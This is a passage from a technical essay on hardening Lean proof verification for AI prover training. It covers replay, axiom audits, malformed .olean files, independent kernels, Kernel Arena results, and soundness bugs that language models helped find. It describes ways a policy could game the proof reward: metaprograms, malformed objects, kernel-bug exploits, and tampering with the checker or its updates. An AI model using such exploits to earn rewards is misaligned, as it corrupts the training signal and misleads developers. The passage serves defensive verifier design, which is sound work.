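Replay closes the gap that Limperg demonstrated and catches errors in Lean's own bookkeeping, but the other guarantees need other checks.

Replay does not establish that the candidate proved the right theorem, or even that the theorem exists, as the missing DeepSeek theorems showed. In an example from Rute, a file that redefines addition and proves 1 + 0 = 0 passes compilation, lean4checker and an axiom audit.

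Extra axioms also pass replay, so an axiom audit is still necessary. The audit is much more reliable if it reads the environment rebuilt by replay, because it then follows terms that the kernel has accepted in the new process rather than whatever the candidate left behind. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, considered checking axioms and comparing statements relatively easy once replay has produced clean versions of the theorems.

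The order matters for `native_decide` as well. The Lean Language Reference warns that replay tools cannot check older proofs of this kind, which rely on Lean's compiler during the kernel check. Since version 4.29.0, the tactic has instead added a separate axiom for each calculation. The kernel can accept that axiom without repeating the calculation, so the proof should now pass replay, and the audit has to reject it. An audit that forbids only the old axiom by name would let the proof through.

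Replay cannot detect a kernel bug such as the one Kumar found, or undo damage the candidate caused while Lean was compiling it. In the 2023 discussion, Anne Baanen pointed out that a candidate's code might replace the checking program with one that approves everything. Morrison found this a little silly, since a C program can replace a C compiler in the same sense. That answer is fair for someone checking a colleague's proof, but not for a training system that runs many candidates on the same machines. Wieser suggested keeping the checker on a read-only file system, and Böving suggested copying the compiled files to an isolated virtual machine and checking them there. Both precautions take little effort compared with the harm an altered reward signal would do.

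### Malformed objects and untrusted .olean files

A compiled file can still be unsafe to load after it is moved to another machine. Carneiro looked for a way that a candidate could run its own code when lean4checker started and influence the result, and found none short of corrupting memory. Breitner then pointed out that Lean loads .olean files without inspecting them, so a file could contain invalid data structures or interfere with other parts of memory.

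Hanson (January 2026) reported in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* that .olean-based replay accepted an object that no safe Lean program could build. The object did not pass a check that first exported the proof to text.

GasStationManager thought the case looked like a kernel bug, since a kernel that handles some data by a special fast route ought to make that route robust. Böving, who works on Comparator, disagreed because the kernel's answer means nothing unless every object it receives comes from the constructors of the safe part of Lean. Checking this everywhere would take a lot of computation, and Böving argued that a kernel cannot guard every memory access against hostile data.

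GasStationManager repaired SafeVerify within hours. The tool was always supposed to reject definitions marked `unsafe`, which opt out of Lean's ordinary guarantees, but it checked for them only after replay, which had already left them out. It now checks before replay. The repair is sensible but covers only one way to create a malformed object. Böving expected that people could make malformed files in quite different ways, and suspected that few had appeared only because hardly anyone in the community had both the skills and the desire to make them.

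He concluded that the only consistent defence is not to load untrusted .olean files. Comparator's checking stage instead reads a text export and rebuilds every object with safe Lean code. The text cannot represent a broken memory reference, and a malformed value either fails to parse or becomes an ordinary value that the kernel can check correctly. The program that writes the export still has to load the .olean file, so it should run in the sandbox with the candidate.

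Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why ordinary users should care about this. He could see why AI companies would worry about a model gaming a Lean proof, but he was more concerned about the security of his own computer. To read a proof properly, people open it in an editor, which runs the author's code. An attacker who compromised a Mathlib reviewer's computer this way could then reach everyone who uses Mathlib, including people who never open a stranger's file.

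Böving agreed that the concern was reasonable and said that Comparator's sandboxing could be adapted to everyday use. He described ordinary Lean as a fast path for well-meaning users that takes shortcuts for speed, while separate checkers deal with hostile users. He gave two reasons for having a stricter judge: automated competitions that pay for proofs need one, and Lean's developers cannot personally refute everyone who posts a simple trick online and claims that Lean is broken. Tsyrklevich was not persuaded by either. The competition site Böving cited used play money at the time because its creator was not confident that the checking was robust.

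Tsyrklevich is right about most individual users. Someone who opens unfamiliar proofs in an editor is at greater risk from the code that runs than from a malformed object in a compiled file. But he makes an exception for AI companies, and that exception applies to a developer who trains a prover. For that developer, replay from .olean files is a useful defence against ordinary environment manipulation, but it is not enough on its own once a policy can write metaprograms that put malformed data into a compiled file.

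## Type checkers written independently of Lean's kernel

An independent checker takes a list of declarations and checks whether each proof term has its stated type under Lean's rules. It doesn't use the kernel's code, so it doesn't necessarily repeat the kernel's errors, as replay does.

Lean's kernel is small enough that one person can write another checker for Lean proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests Lean checkers, lists ones written in Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX, a typesetting language. Using a new language doesn't by itself make a checker independent, because the checker can still copy the kernel's design. It adds less protection the more of that design it copies.

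### The export file

An independent checker could read Lean's .olean files, but it would have to reproduce Lean's memory layout and load untrusted bytes. It can instead read an export file, which the program lean4export writes as a plain-text list of declarations. Each line describes one item, such as a name or an expression, and gives it a number that later lines use to refer to it. In simplified form, the statement of `add_swap` looks like this.

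```
1: the constant Nat
2: variable 0
3: variable 1
4: Nat.add applied to 3 and 2
5: Nat.add applied to 2 and 3
6: the proposition that 4 equals 5
7: for every b of type 1, 6
8: for every a of type 1, 7
theorem add_swap: statement 8, proof 31
```

Variables have numbers instead of names, counting outwards from the innermost "for every", so `b` is variable 0 and `a` is variable 1. Items 9 to 31, not shown, build up the proof term. A real export is much longer because it also contains everything the theorem depends on, down to the definition of the natural numbers, so a checker can start with no definitions loaded.

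An expression that occurs in many places takes up only one line in an export. Even so, the export of all of Mathlib has 112.1 million lines and is 5.9 GB, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

The exporter is a weak point that all these checkers share. If it altered a declaration, every checker would give a correct verdict on the wrong declaration. A verifier therefore also has to compare the exported statement with the reference.

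### Checking add_swap step by step

A checker works out the type of a term from the types of its parts. A variable has the type that the surrounding term gives it, and a constant has the type recorded in the environment. The rule for applying a function to an argument is as follows:

> If f has type ∀ x : A, B and e has type A, then f e has type B with e in place of x.

For example, the library theorem `Nat.zero_add` has type ∀ n, 0 + n = n. Applied to b, it has type 0 + b = b.

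The proof of `add_swap` applies the recursor for natural numbers to a property P, a proof of P(0), a function that turns a proof of P(n) into a proof of P(n + 1), and the number a. Here P(n) is the proposition n + b = b + n. The result has type P(a), which is the statement of the theorem, but the checker must also confirm that each argument has the type the recursor requires. This is difficult for the proof of P(0), because the recursor requires a proof of 0 + b = b + 0 and the candidate supplies `Nat.zero_add b`, which proves 0 + b = b.

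These two propositions differ as text. The checker accepts the proof only if they are definitionally equal, which roughly means that unfolding definitions and computing turns both into the same thing. It compares them piece by piece. The left-hand sides are identical, so it only has to check whether b + 0 equals b. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number.

> x + 0 = x
>
> x + (n + 1) = (x + n) + 1

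The first equation reduces b + 0 to b, so the checker accepts the base case. The checker could not reduce 0 + b the same way, because the second number there is the variable b, and neither equation applies until something is known about b. The statement 0 + b = b therefore needs its own theorem, unlike b + 0 = b.

Much of a checker's design concerns how to avoid unnecessary reduction. According to Carneiro, when Lean's kernel compares two terms, it first tries quick checks, such as whether they are the same object in memory or an earlier comparison already found them equal. It treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal without inspecting them. If both terms apply the same definition, it compares the arguments and unfolds the definition only if that fails. When it reduces a term, it stops as soon as the outermost part is exposed.

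These shortcuts are necessary because the worst-case running time is, in Carneiro's words, "galactically large". Lean4Lean uses the same shortcuts, and Carneiro intends it only for proofs that people actually write, not for adversarial inputs. An adversarial proof can therefore make a checker run for a very long time, though this by itself doesn't make the checker accept a false proof.

A checker can also reject valid proofs. No algorithm finds every equality that Lean's rules allow, so a failed comparison does not show that two terms are different. Because some reductions never end, a practical checker also needs a limit. Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls among its main functions, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib. For a training system, acceptance by a correct checker is conclusive about the proof term, but a rejected proof may still be valid.

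### Recursors and built-in arithmetic

As in replay, a careful checker rebuilds each recursor from the type's constructors and compares the result with the recursor stored in the file.

The construction gives the recursor one case for each constructor. The constructor for 0 takes no arguments, so its case is P(0). The constructor that turns n into n + 1 takes an argument of the type being defined, so its case includes an induction hypothesis and requires a proof that P(n) implies P(n + 1) for every n. The checker also generates the recursor's computation rules. The recursor returns the proof of the first case when it is applied to 0. When it is applied to n + 1, it returns the proof of the second case, which is a function, applied to n and to the recursor's result for n.

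Other types need more work. Two types can refer to each other, as when someone defines the even and the odd numbers together, and then each recursor needs cases for both. A type can also appear inside another one, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Lean 3 translated such definitions into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Lean 4 handles them in the kernel because this is faster, but more code then has to be correct.

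Arithmetic on large numbers involves a similar tradeoff. The number one million is defined as 0 with 1 added a million times, and a checker that followed this definition literally would need enormous terms. Lean's kernel instead stores numbers in the usual computer format and has built-in code for 15 functions, including addition, multiplication and division. For example, it reduces 700,000 + 300,000 by adding the two numbers directly.

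This is correct only if the function named `Nat.add` is addition. When that definition enters the environment, Lean4Lean checks that it satisfies the two equations above, which determine the result for every pair of numbers. Lean's own kernel skips this check. Carneiro calls the omission technically unsound, but notes that an exploit would have to replace Lean's prelude, the file that defines the most basic types, which Lean does not support. That argument is reasonable for a person running Lean normally, but weaker for a checker that receives the prelude in an export from an untrusted candidate. Such a checker should test the definitions itself or compare them with a trusted copy.

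### Lean4Lean

Lean 3 had several independent checkers, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its release history. Lean 4 kept the kernel in C++ but added features such as built-in arithmetic, which introduced some soundness bugs. The old checkers didn't work with Lean 4, so Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean as an independent checker for it.

Carneiro wrote the checker in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so that he could prove theorems about the checker's code. He also copied the structure of the C++ kernel, so the two programs do the same things in the same order. He hopes that a proof about the checker will therefore be good evidence that the same holds for the kernel.

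This choice makes Lean4Lean less independent of the C++ kernel. According to *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's page in the Reservoir package index, Lean4Lean is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some bugs with the C++ kernel. Lean4Lean also imports Lean's data type for expressions, which the C++ kernel uses too, and depends on Lean's compiler. Running Lean4Lean as a second check can catch coding mistakes in the C++ kernel, but it is much less likely to catch a flaw in the method that both programs follow.

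In ordinary use, it works like lean4checker with a different kernel, and users can likewise choose to trust the imports or recheck them. Like lean4checker, it is vulnerable to malformed data because it loads .olean files, and it cannot check older `native_decide` proofs.

Carneiro compared its speed with lean4checker on a single thread.

| Code checked | C++ kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
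| Lean | 37.01 s | 44.61 s | 1.21 |
| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.49 s | 45.74 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib with both of the above | 44.54 min | 58.79 min | 1.32 |

He puts the difference at 20% to 50% and attributes it mainly to Lean's compiler and the way Lean represents data. That is a modest amount of extra time for a second check of a finished library. The difference is about the same in the paper's first and latest versions because the work between them went mostly into proofs.

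### What Carneiro has proved about Lean4Lean

Whether Lean's rules are consistent is a separate question from whether a given program follows them. Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis showed that the rules of Lean 3 lead to no contradiction, provided that standard set theory remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets too large for the standard axioms to prove that they exist. Lean 4 has changed the rules enough that the proof no longer applies directly, although a later thesis by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

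To show that Lean4Lean follows Lean's typing rules, Carneiro wrote a formal definition of the rules in Lean and is proving that the checker's functions agree with it. The first version of his paper described only initial steps. The latest version, in the proceedings of the TYPES 2025 conference, reports proofs for the checker's four central functions, one that infers types, one that compares terms and two that carry out reduction.

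According to the theorem about comparison, if both terms are well-typed and the function returns "true", the terms are equal under Lean's rules. The theorem does not cover cases where the function returns "false" or stops without an answer, so even a complete set of such proofs would rule out false acceptances but not false rejections.

Several parts remain open.

| Property | Status in the latest version |
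|---|---|
| Type inference, reduction and comparison follow the rules in a fixed environment | Proved, but dependent on some of the open items below |
| Inductive types, recursors and access to the fields of a structure follow the rules | The code works, but the proof is unfinished |
| Adding a declaration to the environment is safe | Unfinished |
| A term has only one type, up to definitional equality | Conjecture |
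| Lean's stored information about unbound variables is correct | Assumed, although the assumption is false as stated |

Carneiro considers the most important gap to be the step that adds declarations, because a kernel is unusable without it. The gap for inductive types matters just as much for `add_swap`, whose proof depends on the recursor for natural numbers. The verified part does not yet cover a complete check of this small theorem.

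Carneiro's thesis contained a proof of the conjecture, but one of the technical lemmas turned out to be wrong. He still believes the conjecture. The proof that the checker is correct depends on some form of it, though the consistency result does not.

The false assumption is related to the one soundness bug that the paper reports. To save time, Lean stores with each expression a number showing whether it contains unbound variables. While trying to prove one function correct, Carneiro asked what would happen if this number overflowed. Lean reported an error but continued with the value 0, which means that there are no unbound variables. The kernel could then treat two different terms as equal, which was enough to derive a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed this by making the program stop instead, so expressions that large can no longer get through. But Lean's logic does not represent this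 behavior, so Carneiro has to assume that the stored number is always right.

The faulty number was part of a data type that Lean4Lean shares with the C++ kernel, so running both checkers on the same proof would probably not have revealed the bug. Carneiro found it because he could not prove a theorem about the code, even though the proofs about the code were still far from complete.

### nanoda

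Bailey's Rust program nanoda is closer to what people usually mean by an independent checker. It reads an export file and has its own parser, term representation, and code for inference and comparison. It doesn't run any of Lean's code. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes it as taking a different implementation approach from the official kernel, and it can run on several threads.

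It also lets the user choose which axioms to allow. This is useful in a hardened pipeline because one program can then both check the terms and enforce the axiom policy, without depending on the candidate's Lean process.

A checker such as nanoda still shares with Lean both lean4export, which produces its input, and an understanding of the rules. Someone writing a new checker learns what to accept from documentation and existing checkers, and can repeat a mistake without copying any code. Still, there is no particular reason for a memory error or an arithmetic slip in the C++ kernel to reappear in nanoda, whereas Lean4Lean could inherit at least some errors through the shared data type.

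The arena's notes also mention two practical problems. nanoda gives each thread 16 MiB of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls, and the arena raises this to 256 MiB because some tests need deeper recursion. A training system that kept nanoda's default stack size could therefore reject some valid proofs with deeply nested terms. The arena's connection to nanoda also does not distinguish proofs that break a rule from other failures. This is safe for a reward, because neither earns a pass, but anyone measuring false rejections has to separate the two.

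### How the Lean Kernel Arena scores checkers

The arena runs every checker on the same export files. In the round described here, 97 tests contain invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 contain valid ones that it should accept. Another 30 are corner cases with no expected answer, because they seem not to affect soundness and rarely come up in practice. Many tests are tiny and cover a single rule, such as one about recursors, while the largest are whole libraries.

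A checker can also decline a test. Some do so deliberately because they lack a feature, and the arena counts a crash or a timeout as declining too. Declined tests don't count as errors, which is fair to an author who is honest about what a program cannot do. In training, however, a valid proof that gets no verdict is a false rejection.

The ranking compares checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid proofs they rejected, and last by their time for Mathlib. The results page is undated and the round was still in progress, but the newest checker version is labelled 26 November 2026. The page had 36 entries, including two versions of the official kernel, and these five show the range.

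| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Wrong verdicts | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 0 | 63.0 s |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 0 | 16.0 min |
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 7 | 40.3 min |
| rpylean | Python | 93 | 148 | 4 | 96.3 s |

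The fastest checker, nano-lean, is 32 times faster than the official C++ kernel on this measure. The arena calculates each time by counting the instructions that the processor executes and converting them at a fixed rate of 6 billion a second. Nano-lean's 63 seconds therefore represent about 380 billion instructions, compared with about 12 trillion for the official kernel. Using more threads does not improve a checker's figure, so nanoda gains nothing from its four. The ratio is a good guide to how much computing each check uses, but it does not measure how long the check takes to finish.

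rpylean shows why the ranking works as it does. It gets through Mathlib in about a minute and a half of this adjusted time, yet it accepts four invalid proofs and comes 33rd. In all, 25 entries accept Mathlib, and three of those accept at least one invalid test. Mathlib contains honest proofs, so a program that accepted everything would pass that test too.

Lean4Lean's seven wrong verdicts are all false rejections. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, five are on performance tests and two on larger projects, one of them a 1.5 GB export named `navier-stokes-euler`. Lean4Lean's limit on nested calls may explain some of these failures, but that is a guess. A verifier that required Lean4Lean to accept every proof would reject valid work of this kind. nanoda rejects no valid proof and declines two very small files. Judging by their names, these files use unusual item numbering,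 so ordinary lean4export output may never cause the problem.

Checking times also vary widely between proofs, which overall times don't show. On the test `proj-applied-struct`, the official kernel takes 14 seconds and nanoda 12.8 seconds, while nano-lean takes about a millisecond. On `let-fold`, nanoda takes 1.93 seconds and the official kernel 0.06. A few such terms could take up most of the checking time in a batch of rollouts, and which terms are slow depends on the checker. Fixed overhead matters more on the smallest tests, where nanoda takes about 0.4 milliseconds and Lean4Lean about 29.

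Sound checkers can disagree on the corner cases. On one of them, the official kernel times out, nano-lean accepts the file and Lean4Lean rejects it, and none of these outcomes counts as a mistake. A system that requires all checkers to agree will occasionally reject a proof because of such disagreements.

The 36 entries should not be counted as 36 independent checks. The checkers con-ron, con-agua and con-leche are written in Rust, assembly language and Lean respectively, but they decline exactly the same nine tests. They appear to be three versions of one design, so an error in that design would probably affect all of them. Anyone adding a second checker should consider where its algorithms came from before considering its language or speed.

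A perfect score is also limited evidence of soundness, because the invalid tests cover mistakes that somebody has already thought of. Carneiro argues that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. The tests are good at finding errors in a new program and keeping old mistakes from coming back, and the arena's maintainers ask for more of them to help developers of new checkers. A proof about the code, or a checker with a different design, is more useful against unknown mistakes.

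### Checkers for other proof assistants

Developers of other proof assistants have also built verified checkers. Carneiro mentions Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light, and similar efforts for Isabelle and Metamath Zero. The project most like his own is MetaRocq, a type checker for Rocq (formerly Coq) that is verified in Rocq itself. Its developers have proved more than he has, including that the checker accepts every term the rules allow, a property called completeness that is impossible for full Lean. However, they assume as an axiom that Rocq's guard checker, which decides whether recursive definitions are acceptable, behaves as required, and the guard checker has been a source of soundness bugs. While working on the theory, its developers also found a bug in Rocq. MetaRocq cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks some of the features used there. Carneiro instead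 wrote a checker that could handle all of Mathlib first and left many of the proofs for later. His approach is more practical for anyone who needs to check machine-generated proofs now, provided they don't mistake Lean4Lean for a fully verified checker.

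## When several checkers fail together

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued in *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026) that a second kernel makes proofs much harder to forge. His argument has four premises.

1. A forged proof earns nothing unless every checker accepts it.
2. Each checker examines the whole proof without relying on another checker's verdict.
3. Any one error in a checker lets through only certain invalid proofs.
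4. The checkers' errors are unrelated, so a proof that gets past one checker is no more likely than other invalid proofs to get past the next.

If all this holds, very few invalid proofs can get past every checker. A developer can require a proof to pass several complete, separate checks, and no serious checker accepts everything, so the argument depends on whether the checkers' errors really are unrelated. If two checkers had exactly the same errors, the second would add running time without catching any invalid proofs that the first missed.

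### What unrelated errors would give

The chance that an invalid proof passes two checkers is:

> P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If the errors are unrelated, the last term is the second checker's ordinary error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker accepts one invalid proof in 10,000 and that a training run produces 10 million invalid proofs. One checker would accept about 1,000 of them. Two checkers with unrelated errors would both accept one in 100 million, or an average of 0.1 over the run.

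Now suppose the second checker accepts 5% of the invalid proofs that fool the first. About 50 invalid proofs would then earn a reward, 500 times as many as if the two checkers' errors were unrelated. The second checker is still well worth running, because it catches 95% of the first one's errors. But its overall error rate matters much less than how often it repeats the first checker's errors.

Both calculations assume that invalid proofs arrive at random, but an adversary can study each checker separately. If it takes 1,000 attempts to find an error in either checker, finding a proof that triggers errors in both by chance would take about a million. An adversary who tests the checkers one at a time needs about 2,000 attempts, plus the work of combining the two errors in one proof. Lean's kernel and nanoda are both public, so anyone can test them this way.

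A policy is less able to learn an exploit that fools every checker if training rewards it only when all of them accept its proof. A proof that fools just one checker gets no reward, so training does not reinforce one part of a combined exploit. Partial credit for passing some of the checkers would remove this protection.

An error in each of two checkers doesn't automatically let an invalid proof past both, because both must accept every invalid step. If a proof contains one invalid step that only Lean's kernel accepts and another that only nanoda accepts, each checker rejects the proof because of the step that only the other accepts. Getting past both is much easier when one checker's error is a missing check. That checker ignores part of the proof, so an adversary can fill that part with whatever the other checker wrongly accepts.

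### Searching for kernel bugs with language models

*Kernel Arena Update* (Breitner, February 2026) listed three complete kernels: the official one, Lean4Lean and nanoda. Each had passed all the arena's tests, though not all three at the same time. By the end of July, people had found a proof of `False` that could get past each of them, often with help from a language model.

Stérin tried such a search on several kernels in March 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. The Lean results fit the argument for a second kernel, since nanoda's errors did not turn up in the official one. But finding no proof of `False` in the official kernel is weak evidence that it has no bugs, because a stronger model or a different search might find some.

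The Lean Kernel Arena has preserved two nanoda bugs as tests, and the official kernel rejects the invalid proof in both. *Test "level-imax-leq"* covers a bug in how nanoda compared universe levels. In one case nanoda accepted a comparison that amounted to 1 ≤ 0, which was enough to turn a proof of `True` into a proof of `False`. *Test "nat-rec-rules"* covers a simpler mistake. nanoda was supposed to compare a recursor's stored computation rules with rules it had generated itself, but it compared the stored rules with themselves, so it accepted any rules at all.

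The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "constlevels"* triggered a bug in the official kernel. When a constant had the wrong number of universe levels, the kernel continued as if a step had succeeded and corrupted its own memory. It crashed in the arena, while nanoda rejected the file. Independent checkers are most useful against errors like this, which come from the implementation details of one program.

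The official kernel had done well until July, when Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.32.1 on 22 July. It concerned opaque declarations, whose bodies the kernel hides from later proofs. The kernel already checked that definitions and theorems contained no free variables, which are variables that nothing in the expression introduces, but it failed to check the bodies of opaque declarations.

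According to Lean's release notes (2026) for that version, a metaprogram could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was unaffected because it checks the proof in a different process. The bug was therefore serious for anyone who relied on Lean's initial check, but it did not give an adversary a new way to attack a hardened pipeline.

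### The Collatz "disproof"

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that seemed to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture.

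Kumar had produced the file with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576 in Lean's public bug list. The developers say they had a fix within an hour, in an account that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

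The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel replaces "list of trees", where "trees" is the list type's parameter, with an auxiliary type and checks that type instead. Some types have phantom parameters, which do not appear in any of their constructors. For example, a type of measurements might have a unit as its parameter but store only a number. Phantom parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the arguments supplied for them. An ill-typed argument could then lead to a proof of `False`. The repair makes the kernel check these arguments too.

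Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same arguments and reports the error. A metaprogram had to send the definition directly to the kernel. The kernel did examine the declaration, which it does not do in environment manipulation, so replay would have accepted it again.

Comparator did not stop the proof either, and could miss it even with all its other protections working correctly. The faulty expression is part of a definition, so it survives export to text. Comparator then gives the exported definition to Lean's kernel, which runs outside the sandbox and lacked the same check. An axiom audit would have found nothing suspicious, because the resulting proof of `False` uses no axioms, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

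nanoda should have caught the error, because it did check the arguments that the kernel skipped. But Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda through an unrelated bug. That version did not verify the type name stored in a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structure. The file put such a projection where Lean's kernel did not look. Lean's kernel skipped the expression and nanoda accepted it, so the same invalid step got past both.

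Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available. If he is right, bugs in different checkers may surface at about the same time even if their causes are unrelated. Suppose each of two checkers has a known but unrepaired bug on ten days a year. If those days fall at random, they overlap for about a quarter of a day a year on average. If the same new model exposes both bugs in the same week, the overlap could last several days.

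Lean's developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both checkers up to date. This is true of nanoda, whose repair was available before Kumar published, but not of every independent checker. According to the postmortem, the kernel bug also affected Lean4Lean because it had copied this part of the official implementation, so an adversary would have needed only one bug to get past both Lean4Lean and the official kernel.

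Frequent updates have their own risk. A Hacker News reader worried about plans to track new nanoda versions daily, because a model might try to tamper with the checker's distribution instead of finding a soundness bug. The reader expected such attempts to become much more common than soundness bugs. That is only a prediction, but a training system should not install a new checker automatically just because the old one is risky. Someone should first confirm where the new version came from and test it on proofs known to be valid or invalid.

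### Errors in more than one kernel

The Collatz file needed two different bugs. Lean's developers later repaired an error for which one was apparently enough.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a checker must prevent anyone from storing data in a proof and taking it out again. Otherwise one proof of a proposition could contain the value "true" and another "false", and the two values would be equal too.

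To enforce this, the kernel has to work out whether a type is a proposition. It computed the type's own type and checked whether the result was `Prop`, the type of all propositions. When the computation got stuck before reaching an answer, the kernel treated the type as not a proposition and allowed data to come out. The repaired kernel stops with an error instead.

According to Lean's description of the repair, nanoda accepted the same invalid proof. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that errors in separate kernels are unrelated. It suggests that both programs treated "no answer" as "no". Two programmers could easily make this mistake without copying any code, since ordinary proofs probably give them little reason to think about what happens when there is no answer.

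The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* contains a proof that this repair rules out. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel and an arena entry called still-nanoda both accept the proof, while the current versions of nanoda and the official kernel reject it.

A related group of bugs came from a record the official Lean kernel kept, to save time, of equalities it had already found. Lean's method of comparing terms is not transitive, so it can find that a equals b and b equals c without finding that a equals c. This can cause Lean to reject a valid proof but does not by itself make it accept a false one. The record, however, did treat equality as transitive, and the kernel consulted it only if the two terms had the same hash, a short number computed from a term to speed up comparisons. The kernel's answer to whether a equals c could therefore depend on whether a and c happened to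 have the same hash.

In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the affected kernels produce inconsistent results at two stages of building a recursor. The recursor's type requires an induction hypothesis, but its computation rule omits it. This mismatch is enough to prove `False`. Rebuilding the recursor during replay does not catch the error, because the affected kernels reproduce the same faulty recursor. Checkers that construct it independently reject the file.

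The same record of equalities caused the error in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, where the kernel gives inconsistent answers about whether a type is a proposition. The official kernel accepted both proofs in versions 4.28.0 to 4.33.0, so the release that followed the Collatz fix still had this bug despite its many kernel repairs. The developers then replaced the record with one that does not depend on the order of comparisons.

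Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to generate another variant. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* explains that this variant gets data out of a proposition through a recursor instead of a projection. A checker that blocked only the projection would have missed it. The official repair stops both routes because it rejects the unclear type itself.

The table shows which kernels accepted the invalid proofs, leaving out programs that only read the file and do not check it.

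| Test | Guarantee that failed | Official kernel | Others known to have accepted the proof or had the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nested-unused-param` | Every argument has a valid type | Accepted | Lean4Lean, before its repair |
| `rec-missing-ih` | A recursor's rules match its type | Accepted | rpylean, nyaya |
| `proj-of-stuck-prop` | Nobody can take data out of a proof | Accepted | None |
| `proj-of-subst-prop` | Nobody can take data out of a proof | Accepted | still-nanoda |
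| `rec-of-subst-prop` | Nobody can take data out of a proof | Accepted | None |
| `level-imax-leq` | The checker compares universe levels correctly | Rejected | nanoda, before its repair |
| `nat-rec-rules` | Stored recursor rules match generated ones | Rejected | nanoda, before its repair |

In every row, at least one other checker rejects the proof, so an extra kernel would have helped if the developer had chosen the right one. The table cannot show how often checkers share errors, because people look hardest at the official kernel and the arena includes only errors that somebody has found. The arena also records current results for most checkers, so a checker that once had the same bug may appear only in its repaired version.

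In a smaller example of related errors, three pieces of code ignored the type name in a projection. The old nanoda did not verify it. The official kernel did not check it when comparing two projections until Lean 4.33.0, and a library function that lists the constants in an expression omitted it until a later change. Lean's developers do not describe either change as fixing a known soundness bug. The programmers probably overlooked the name because a checker can usually infer it from the rest of the expression. Programmers are likely to overlook information that seems redundant, whichever language they use.

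### Source text, metaprograms and exported proofs

A candidate in a training run can contain metaprograms, so a bug that requires one is still dangerous there. For a verifier that checks exported proofs, the most important factor is whether the faulty declaration survives export.

Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 list 12 kernel changes and describe five of them as repairs of soundness bugs or issues. Three of the five, including the free-variable bug that Hulin found, do not affect Comparator. The other two affect it unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda. One is the Collatz bug, and the other concerns universe levels that simplify to the level of propositions. The remaining seven changes address possible problems or add checks as a precaution.

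The first fix for nested types was also incomplete. The kernel now checked that the arguments it had once ignored were well typed, but not that they followed another rule about how a type may refer to itself in its own definition. Lean's release notes (2026) for the second release candidate of 4.34.0 describe a change that enforces this rule. Lean's release notes (2026) for the final version, released on 14 September, report three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI.

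Ordinary source code could not trigger either of the July bugs. The arena does not classify the equality bugs this way, and a verifier should not rely on their needing a metaprogram.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a fault that could be triggered using only a library function that any Lean file can call. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem, with check marks in the editor. Anthropic had recently announced a real formal proof, 13 million lines long.

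The fault was a mismatch, outside the kernel, between Lean's logical definition of a function that extracts part of a string and the compiled version. For the same extreme input, one returned an empty string and the other returned the original text. By using `native_decide` for the compiled result and ordinary evaluation for the other, the proof could show that an empty string was not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days later.

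The compiled result entered the proof as an axiom, which every correct checker would accept, so more kernels would not have solved this problem. An axiom audit exposed it at once. Besides the three standard axioms, the list contained one that `native_decide` had created for this theorem alone, and its name included the theorem's name.

### How much belongs in a kernel

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, used the Collatz case to question the size of Lean's kernel. He wrote that he was not gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He objected to the amount of machinery that has to be correct.

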